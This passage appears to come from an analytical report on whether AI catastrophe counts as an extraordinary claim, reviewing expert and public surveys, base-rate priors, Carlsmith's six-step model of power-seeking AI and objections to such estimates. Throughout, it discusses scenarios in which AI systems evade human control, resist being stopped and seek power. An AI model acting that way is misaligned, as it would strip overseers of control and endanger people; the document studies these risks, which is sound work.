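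This disagreement matters little for AI. Our species has survived volcanoes and asteroids for about 300,000 years, which may be considerable evidence about how dangerous they are. But highly capable AI has existed for only a few years, so our survival so far is little evidence about its danger.

### When disbelief is a good sign

A strong feeling that something can't be true is worth heeding when it comes from experience. A mechanic who has heard thousands of engines may be right to reject a customer's theory before she can say why, because she has often found out afterwards whether her hunches were correct. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligent machines.

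Karnofsky suggests a way to test the feeling. He thinks that when people find a claim "too wild", they usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look very unlikely. If a founder says her company will be the next Google, we think of how few start-ups, out of a huge number, ended up anything like Google. Stating the comparison provides a prior probability that others can check, and the founder can try to show why her company is different. Karnofsky says he first reacted the same way to forecasts of transformative AI this century. He still considers the reaction reasonable, but he gave it up after working through the comparisons that might justify it.

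If a critic can't name any such comparison, her disbelief may come only from unfamiliarity. In that case it matters whether other people share her disbelief, especially the people who know the subject best.

### Public opinion

Most Americans don't seem to find the idea absurd. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent said it was "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026).

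These answers are hard to convert into probabilities, since "somewhat likely" might mean 10 per cent to one person and 60 per cent to another. Respondents also risk nothing by giving them. SmarterArticles points out that people who say they expect disaster carry on using chatbots, which 85 per cent of users in the same poll found at least somewhat helpful. This could mean that the belief is shallow, but it could equally mean that people see no point in giving up a useful tool when doing so wouldn't make anyone safer.

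A more recent survey collected numerical estimates, though for much smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel on the future of AI, questioned experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the public put the chance of AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35 per cent, the median expert at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent. On this question, at least, the people with more knowledge or a better forecasting record gave higher estimates.

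### Expert opinion

The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It carried out the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

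The relevant question asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is very close to AI catastrophe as defined here. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when AI Impacts asked the same question in 2023, 1,321 researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

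The median doubled, but researchers' opinions probably changed much less. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the latest round, 51 per cent of 1,489 researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. If slightly more had answered below 10 per cent, the median would have fallen, perhaps back to 5, because people tend to choose round numbers. In 2023, the share giving at least 10 per cent was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question.

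Other groups have answered narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, both if AI remained a capable assistant in 2030 and if it could match or surpass the best humans by then. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive.

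| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, after rapid progress | 10% |
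| 29 AI experts | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. A loss of control that killed nobody would count only in the first two rows, and the death of a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction. Some surveys use "catastrophic" for much less. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a single large hurricane can cause, counted as catastrophic.

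### Is a 10 per cent chance extraordinary?

People don't ordinarily call an event with a 1 in 10 chance extraordinary. Someone who started from the researchers' median of 10 per cent would need new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to think catastrophe as likely as not, and 891 to be 99 per cent sure of it. So if the researchers are roughly right, the maxim is still a serious obstacle to claiming that catastrophe is nearly certain, but a small one to claiming that it is a real possibility.

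The researchers' figures already include whatever arguments and evidence the respondents had come across, so the figures aren't priors in the strict sense. Anyone who adopts the 10 per cent and then raises it because of those same arguments counts them twice.

The most common reply is that worried people are more likely to take part. Some groups clearly do select themselves. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 per cent, and 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25 per cent in February 2026. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading it. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions came from an "AI-doomer,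 existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that human-level AI would exist.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* has good answers to the charge of selection bias. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only 10.3 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent. Selection may also bias the results the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio adds that AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few people from the leading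 AI companies, which now publish less.

But this defence strengthens a different objection. If people who have barely thought about the question give the same answer as everyone else, their answer can hardly come from expertise. Five per cent may be what a cautious person says when she can't rule something out. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on civilisation, and Karnofsky notes that no established field of experts studies such questions.

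The researchers' other answers support this doubt. In the latest AI Impacts survey, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave 2098. Nor does the risk seem to dominate their thinking. Portfolio cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. (A person can consistently think a disaster 5 per cent likely and worry more about something else.)

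*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* describes asking 241 models the AI Impacts question and getting the estimate in its title. The models don't provide an independent second opinion, because they learned from what people have written, most likely including reports of the earlier surveys.

So the surveys are poor evidence for any particular number, but they are much better evidence that informed people don't find AI catastrophe incredible. Even a hesitant 5 per cent is far more than they would give to levitation. If the researchers are only guessing, their guesses could as easily be too low as too high. Experts have wrongly dismissed claims before, as the academicians did when they explained away the stone from Lucé.

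The critic's best support among these figures is the estimate from the superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy on other questions, although mostly about events only months or a few years away. Their estimate of 0.38 per cent is about 1 chance in 260, and raising it to 5 per cent would take new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 14. That is substantial evidence, but modest compared with what a miracle would need. To demand much stronger evidence, a critic has to defend a much lower prior, and she can't do that by pointing to the claim's novelty or her own disbelief.

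## How probable AI catastrophe is before the detailed evidence

A critic who calls AI catastrophe extraordinary needs a low prior probability and a stated source for it. Surveys can't provide this prior, because the respondents had already heard at least some of the arguments. People have instead tried to estimate one by counting centuries, counting years of unsuccessful research, comparing AI with earlier inventions or other species, or dividing the catastrophe scenario into steps. Their estimates range from below 1 in 10 million to above 1 in 10.

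### One century among many

If AI kills everyone or takes permanent control in the next few decades, ours will surely be the most important century in history, so anyone who expects this must also believe that they live at a very unusual time. In "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?", the philosopher William MacAskill raised doubts about whether we do. His argument, as Karnofsky notes, is more about people than centuries. If humanity has a long future, hardly any of the people who will ever live can be among the most influential, so each of us should start by assuming that we aren't.

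Karnofsky estimates the prior probability that any given century is the most important. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the total is 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, and the prior is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

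He thinks the lower figures are wrong because centuries are not alike. For most of human history there were few people and technology barely changed, but civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and spacecraft. He finds it reasonable to expect that our descendants will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 1,000 centuries, or that they have a 10 per cent chance of doing so in the next 100 centuries. Either assumption gives each century a chance of about 1 in 1,000.

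His own estimate is 15 to 30 per cent. He gives a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate scientific progress arrives this century, at least an even chance that humans then cease to be the main force in world events, and at least an even chance that whatever replaces them can found a civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying the three gives about 17 per cent. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180 to reach 15 per cent, or about 430 to reach 30 per cent. Someone who starts at 1 in 100,000 needs likelihood ratios a hundred times as large.

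A ratio of 180 is high, but basic facts about the present may supply part of it. Karnofsky estimates that the world economy can't keep growing at its current rate for more than about another 80 centuries. If the decisive century is certain to come while growth is still fast, there are only about 80 candidates, and ours has a prior probability of 1 in 80. The remaining evidence then has to supply a ratio of only 14 to 34. A critic can reject either assumption. For example, giving the decisive century only a 10 per cent chance of ever coming lowers the prior for ours to 1 in 800.

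Toby Ord, another philosopher, objected to giving every century an equal share of the probability. Extinction can happen only once, so it can happen in a late century only if humanity has survived all the earlier ones. This makes it more likely to fall in an early century than a late one. Laplace's rule of succession has the same effect. If we count the 100 centuries of civilisation as trials in which nothing decisive happened, the chance of a decisive event in the next century is 1 in 102. If we count all 3,000 or so centuries of our species, the chance is about 1 in 3,000. The rule doesn't specify which count to use, and the choice changes the answer about thirtyfold.

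Karnofsky also distrusts this kind of argument because it would lead people who really do live in the most important century to conclude that they don't, but that alone doesn't make the argument flawed. Someone holding the winning lottery ticket is right to expect to lose before the draw, and is mistaken only if she still expects to lose after hearing her number read out.

Another weakness of the argument favours the critic. A century could be the most important because things went well, so a prior for catastrophe built this way has to be lower than 1 in 1,000, reduced by the share of decisive centuries that turn out well. Karnofsky's 15 to 30 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe either, because it includes futures run by "digital people" (computer simulations of human minds), and some of those futures might be benign.

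### How long researchers have been trying

A second approach starts with the arrival of the technology. In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a report on what he called semi-informative priors for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. As Karnofsky describes it, Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and since then had received only a yearly note on how long people had been trying, how much they had invested and whether they had succeeded.

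Laplace's rule can turn a record of failures into a forecast. After *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). By 2021 researchers had tried for 65 years without building artificial general intelligence, so the rule gives them a 15/81 chance, or about 19 per cent, of succeeding in the fifteen years to 2036. But the same rule would have given them an even chance in their first year, which is far too high. If we set the first-year chance at 1 in 300 and adjust the rule to match, the figure for 2036 drops to 4 per cent. Davidson also measured effort by researchers' time and by computing power, both of which have grown much faster than the number of years.

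| Arrival by | Davidson's best guess (range) | Karnofsky's estimate | Likelihood ratio needed to get from one to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% (1–18%) | over 10% | 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% (3–25%) | about 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% (5–35%) | about 67% | 8 |

The two men were forecasting slightly different things, since Karnofsky counts any AI that can automate science. Still, a ratio of 8 is modest. Karnofsky concludes that the burden of proof on anyone who forecasts such AI this century is not enormous.

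These estimates date from 2021. A third of the time to 2036 has since passed, but companies have also put far more money and computing power into AI than they had in all the years before. This growth matters in Davidson's approach because the chance of success depends on the amount of future effort relative to past effort. By December 2024, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042.

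It has also become harder to say what would count as success. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, give an example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). More than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus had jointly put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by scores in graduate examinations.

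Other historical evidence makes early arrival look less likely. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and AI that automated science might push this to 100 per cent or more. Karnofsky says this steady growth makes him sceptical of dates before 2036. But over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and one model that extrapolates the acceleration predicts explosive growth beginning between 2043 and 2065. The model fits the industrial revolution poorly, so he treats it only as a reason to keep an open mind. People also point to past failed predictions about AI, but he finds that the excessive hopes for human-level machines came mainly between 1956 and 1973, and that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was for narrower commercial products.

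These figures are estimates of the chance that such AI arrives, so to get a probability of catastrophe we have to multiply them by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Using Davidson's 20 per cent for arrival by 2100, someone who puts that second chance at 25 per cent gets a 5 per cent probability of catastrophe, and someone who puts it at 1 per cent gets 0.2 per cent. Decades of failure to build such AI don't help us choose between 25 per cent and 1 per cent.

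### Earlier inventions and other species

For that second number, critics point out that no invention has yet ended humanity. That is true, although nobody would have survived to report an exception. The probability we infer from this record depends on which inventions we count. If we count a thousand major inventions, from the plough to the smartphone, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 1,002 chance of ending humanity. If we count only inventions that could plausibly threaten the whole species, there may be just two so far, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and the same rule gives 1 in 4. Neither figure deserves much trust, and the second is so high mainly because two trials provide almost no evidence.

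The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), gives a reason to doubt that AI belongs in either list. A crashed plane or a melted reactor does what he calls passive damage. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to avoid the clean-up. An AI system with the wrong goals might work against the people trying to stop it, and might plan better than they do. If he is right, our success in containing earlier inventions is weaker evidence than it looks, because we mostly learned from accidents that didn't resist our efforts to study and contain them.

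People who worry about AI prefer to compare it with a more capable species. They argue that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans mainly because humans are more intelligent, so we should be wary of building something more intelligent than ourselves. Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Human power may also owe more to culture and technology than to individual brains, since a lone, uneducated human would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas developers control much of the process of making AI.

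This class doesn't give a single number either. More than 150 of the world's roughly 11,000 bird species, or between 1 and 2 per cent, have died out since 1500, mostly because of people. But the share of bird species that still have a future humans couldn't take away is far smaller than 98 per cent. AI catastrophe includes both extinction and permanent loss of control, so the comparison suggests a low figure for extinction and a very high one for loss of control. However, no bird species ever had the control over its future that humanity arguably has, so none could lose it.

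### Carlsmith's six steps

If no past case is close enough, we can try to estimate the probability of each step in the scenario separately. Carlsmith did this in April 2021 for one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems escape human control and seek power for themselves by 2070. He gave each of six steps a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had come true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters to do the same for his six steps, and the table compares their median answers with his.

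| Step | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
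| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The last step, that losing power would drastically reduce the value of humanity's future, is partly an ethical claim. A permanent loss of control already counts as an AI catastrophe in this report, so the figures to compare are those without this step, 5.4 and 0.5 per cent.

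A critic can consistently call Carlsmith's conclusion extraordinary even though no step in his column looks extraordinary, because the conclusion's probability depends on how many steps there are and how probable each one is. Ten heads in a row have a chance of 1 in 1,024, though each toss is unremarkable. If six steps each had a probability of about 32 per cent, the conclusion would have a probability of 1 in 1,000. At 10 per cent each, it would be 1 in a million. A critic who thinks the conclusion wildly improbable can use the list to find out which steps she rejects. The superforecasters gave the first three steps higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. They gave lower probabilities to failures doing great damage, and especially to that damage growing into a complete loss of control.

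He is uncertain at the same points. He expects smaller failures to serve as warnings before any failure costs a trillion dollars, and thinks companies would have strong incentives to avoid one that large. He also says that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is a long way from the end of human control. But he expects the least responsible developers to deploy risky systems first and others to follow to avoid falling behind.

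Carlsmith asks readers to treat his numbers as tentative. When he put in the lowest and highest values he could defend, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to over 10 per cent. Unlike a prior based on counting centuries, his estimate draws on how advanced AI would probably behave. But he made it before researchers had run most of the experiments on today's systems, so it can serve as a starting point for judging those experiments.

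### Steps and routes the list leaves out

Lists of this kind have misled people before. In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky called the error the "multiple stage fallacy" and divided it into three mistakes, according to Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe. People don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they assume that the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other ways to reach the same outcome. They also give every stage a middling probability, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

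The superforecasters' answers may show the effect. Multiplying their medians gives 0.2 per cent, but when asked directly for the probability that all six steps would happen, they gave 1 per cent. Some gap is to be expected because medians don't multiply exactly, so the effect may not explain all of it. Carlsmith tried to guard against the problem by redoing his calculation with three steps instead of six, and by estimating the probability that things go right at each step instead of wrong. He still got about 5 per cent, though he conceded that by then he was used to his own figures.

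Harms shows that the same trick can just as easily make catastrophe look likely. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive the first year, then the second, and so on. A person who knows nothing about a year as remote as 2093 might think a 99 per cent chance of surviving it is reasonable. If she gives every year 99 per cent, she gets a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century. The number of stages and how they are described can therefore raise or lower the answer.

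He was replying to the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had reached an estimate of 2.6 per cent in five stages. The blogger gave a 10 per cent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70 per cent that ordinary training makes them safe, 70 per cent that better methods succeed if ordinary training fails, 60 per cent that people see the danger in time and shut the systems down, and 20 per cent that the systems couldn't defeat humanity even if they tried. The blogger defended the method by pointing out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when a prediction depends on several things going wrong. That is fair, and Silver's failure doesn't show that every long list is biased.

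Omitting routes to catastrophe is a more serious problem. The blogger's five stages leave out people deliberately using an obedient superintelligence to do terrible harm. He gave that a separate 8 per cent, three times his figure for the route the five stages describe. Harms adds that humans might lose control gradually, by being outcompeted, without any single system rebelling. Carlsmith accepts that his own argument omits some routes and calls his total a lower bound. He would add only a percentage point or two for other ways AI might seek power, and he leaves out misuse altogether.

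Some of the disagreement is about how the conditions for catastrophe combine. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive, in the terms of *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, because catastrophe requires every condition to hold. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, has a disjunctive model, in which any of several conditions would be enough. Yet when Soares filled in the three-step version of Carlsmith's model in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He thought that figure a little low because catastrophe could also happen by routes outside the list. The format therefore can't account for most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5 per cent and Soares's 77 per cent, and Soares took the gap as a sign that he and Carlsmith disagree about AI.

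Other critics think the list is too short. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Nuño Sempere says forecasters should separately estimate the probability that AI causes a disaster and the probability that humanity then goes extinct. He also complains that people around him treated low estimates from such lists as errors to correct. He would give some weight to the possibility that the method is biased and some to the possibility that the estimates are low because catastrophe really does require many things to go wrong.

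Sempere also thinks the balance of arguments is misleading, because a small, clever group has spent years producing reasons to fear AI and no comparable group has spent years looking for reasons not to. People who hear the case and put the danger at one in a million will work on something else, so the best sceptical arguments may never get written. He compares this to Christian apologetics, where the defenders can answer every objection because they, unlike their critics, work on it full time. This is a good reason to discount the feeling that one side keeps winning the debate, but how much to discount it is unclear, and Sempere's own estimate of the danger is still about 10 per cent.

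### Can anyone justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to put a probability on AI catastrophe. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory, or her own judgement and record. They accept that people may guess for their own purposes, but argue that a government that restricts what people do because of a probability must be able to explain that probability to those who are worse off as a result.

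They look at the past cases that forecasters have used as reference classes, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and conclude that none is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also contrast AI with asteroids, where theory does support an estimate. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how an impact's size relates to its frequency, so they can estimate how often a rock big enough to cause a global disaster will arrive, although nobody has seen one. There is no such relation between the failures of today's AI and a loss of human control.

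That leaves judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too low to distinguish from zero on the organisers' graph. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, even though participants had a financial incentive to persuade one another over several months.

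They say a good forecasting record can't settle who is right, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated fears of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she never reports less than 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

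The calculation depends on mixing rare events with common ones. If we tested both forecasters only on events with a true probability below 1 per cent, a few thousand events would be enough to reveal the second forecaster's error, because she would expect about one in a hundred to happen and only half that many would. But nobody has run such a test on questions that resemble AI catastrophe, so the superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars is still little evidence of whether their 0.38 per cent estimate is too high or too low.

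Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which makes it safer to guess too high than too low. These are fair reasons for suspicion, but selection can also make estimates too low, as it may among researchers who are optimistic about their own field.

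A reader of the essay replied that this uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why we shouldn't also want policies that do good if the risk is high.

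Narayanan and Kapoor's argument weakens step (2) even more. If no reference class fits, none supports a prior of one in a million either, so a critic can't dismiss every estimate as guesswork and still treat the claim as known to be improbable. She can say that nobody has justified an estimate of 10 per cent, but to call the claim extraordinary in the maxim's sense, she has to justify a low estimate, and their argument gives her reasons to think that she can't.

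Another reader argued that everyone's estimates depend on how they expect people to respond to the danger. If we were sure we would deflect any asteroid that threatened the Earth, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but we would still need to watch for them. We can at least estimate how often asteroids would hit us if we did nothing, whereas AI has no such baseline because companies normally try to make their products controllable in order to sell them. A low estimate may therefore rest on the belief that people will take the danger seriously, and Harms objects to using such an estimate as a reason not to take it seriously.

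### Why argument moves so few people

If the disagreement came from arguments that one side hadn't heard, a long conversation should reduce it. In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants were split into a concerned group of experts on AI or existential risk and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. They spent about two months reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds.

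The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The ratio between the two groups' odds fell from about 330 to about 210. The participants also looked for events that might bring their estimates closer together by 2030, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point.

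Under Bayes' rule, we would expect something like this if the two groups began with very different priors and heard the same moderate evidence. It would also fit two groups that began with similar views long ago and have since judged the same arguments differently. The study can't fully separate these explanations, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so the medians are weak evidence of what other people think.

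Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 44 would raise the sceptics' final estimate from 0.12 per cent to 5 per cent. The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and counted a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was then 30 per cent and the concerned group's 40 per cent. Part of the change comes from counting milder outcomes, but much of the sceptics' doubt was probably about whether AI could do so much harm so soon.

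## Whether "advanced AI will turn out well" is also an extraordinary claim

People who fear AI sometimes turn the maxim against the optimists. They argue that nobody has lived alongside machines more capable than humans, so the prediction that advanced AI will turn out well is as extraordinary as the prediction that it will turn out badly. Optimists would then need extraordinary evidence too. If this argument works, critics can't apply the maxim to only one side.

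### The case for symmetry

The forum post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* goes further, arguing that AI ruin is the ordinary claim and safe AI is the "extremist viewpoint". It starts from five "axioms": AI only ever gets better, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI with human values, AI will compete with people for finite resources, and nobody can stop an AI that is more intelligent than they are.

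One reader replied that all rational people think their conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this test nobody would ever be making an extraordinary claim. The axioms are also less certain than the word "axiom" suggests. AI could keep improving without overtaking people at everything, and the axiom that nobody can stop it assumes much of what the writer wants to prove. If each axiom has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, all five together have a 59 per cent chance. At 80 per cent each, the figure is 33 per cent. That is alarming, but expecting AI to be safe would not be an extreme view.

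Another reader pointed out that companies can't sell an AI that ignores its users, so developers have to solve part of the control problem as they go. Control that is good enough for a chatbot may not be enough for a superintelligence, but this reader thought that gap mattered only if superintelligence arrives suddenly rather than through small improvements in both ability and control.

Roman Yampolskiy makes a better argument for symmetry, that nobody has shown people can control superhuman AI. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, points to the poor security of ordinary software, whose makers disclaim all responsibility for whether it works in the terms users must accept. He adds that someone might build a malevolent AI on purpose, and he thinks nothing could be done about that. That possibility shows there is some danger, but to cause a catastrophe the builder would also have to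 defeat everyone else's defences, including their AI. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence of risk is weaker for superintelligence than for existing systems, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. For the same reason, nobody can test the claim that a superintelligence would stay under control.

In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky makes a similar argument about whether our descendants, human or digital, will settle the galaxy. He thinks AI could make this possible by 2100, which would place us at the start of the brief period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy becomes populated. He admits this sounds like a delusion of grandeur. But if it takes 500 years, or even 100,000, we still live at almost the same point in the galaxy's history, so the cautious view is nearly as strange. Anyone who is sure it will never happen must be very confident about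 the limits of technology, the choices of distant generations or the certainty of extinction. Karnofsky thinks it more likely than not that something will prevent settlement, but he would find it odd to call that overwhelmingly likely.

If every view of the future is strange, we can't use strangeness to choose between them. This point is useful against a critic who rejects AI catastrophe because it sounds like science fiction, but it doesn't make safe AI improbable. As Karnofsky notes, AI could also spread through the galaxy after destroying humanity, so his argument favors neither a benign outcome nor a catastrophe.

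### Why a claim and its denial can't both be improbable

The symmetry argument is right that neither outcome has a precedent. Humanity has never lost control of its future to machines, or kept control alongside machines more capable than itself. But the maxim applies only to improbable claims, and a claim and its denial can't both be improbable, because their probabilities add up to 100 per cent. If catastrophe has a prior probability of 5 per cent, a benign outcome has a prior probability of 95 per cent. An optimist who accepts that prior and claims only that catastrophe is unlikely needs no further evidence, though she still needs a reason for the 5 per cent, as anyone would for any other figure.

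"No catastrophe" starts with this advantage because it covers so many futures. AI might be less capable than its developers hope, governments might ban it, or it might stay under human control. An optimist who predicts just one of these futures loses the advantage. Suppose she predicts that developers will build superhuman AI by 2040 and keep it under control. If they have a 50 per cent chance of building it by then, and a 70 per cent chance of controlling it if they do, her forecast has a 35 per cent chance of being right. It is more likely to be wrong than right, even though the chance of uncontrolled superhuman AI by 2040 is only 15 per cent on the same figures. Each detail she adds, such as a cure for cancer, makes her forecast less probable.

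Optimists can also make an extraordinary claim by being too confident. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111 in favour of a benign outcome to lower her estimate to 1 in 1,000, and a ratio of about 111,000 to lower it to 1 in a million.

In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviews the podcast host Prakash Narayanan, who expects AI to start improving itself within a year. Prakash gives a 5 per cent chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded for a silicon replacement. Yet he calls the probability of doom by then "literally zero", because AI has many competing players and somebody has to pay for every data centre, so no single system can take control of the future. No evidence could bring the probability down to zero. Competition might well reduce the danger, but it can't eliminate it, since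 many competing systems could push people aside without any one of them winning.

### Four outcomes

To say that AI will turn out well is to lump together several different futures. We can divide the possibilities into four:

- AI stalls before it becomes much more capable than people.
- AI goes far, and people keep it under control.
- AI goes far and nobody controls it, but it is harmless.
- AI causes a catastrophe.

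"Harmless" here covers only systems that nobody directs but that still leave people in charge of their own affairs.

Someone with no idea which outcome to expect might give each a 25 per cent chance. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. But the probabilities then depend on how we divide the possibilities.

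| How we divide the future | Equal share for each | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 50% | 50% |
| The four outcomes, with catastrophe split into extinction and survival without control | 20% | 40% |
| The four outcomes | 25% | 25% |
| The four outcomes, with stalling split into technical limits, lack of money and a ban | 17% | 17% |
| Yes-or-no questions in turn: does AI go far, does it escape control, does it do lasting harm? | 50% for each answer | 12.5% |

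The facts about AI are the same in every row. A pessimist can raise the probability of catastrophe by listing more ways to die, and an optimist can lower it by listing more ways for a company to fail. So the 75 per cent that the plain four-way split gives to benign outcomes isn't evidence that AI is safe by default.

The list is more useful for finding out what optimists believe. Some expect AI to stall. Andreessen expects it to become very capable and stay under control, while Melanie Mitchell doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. All of them reject the prediction of catastrophe, but evidence for one of their reasons may count against another.

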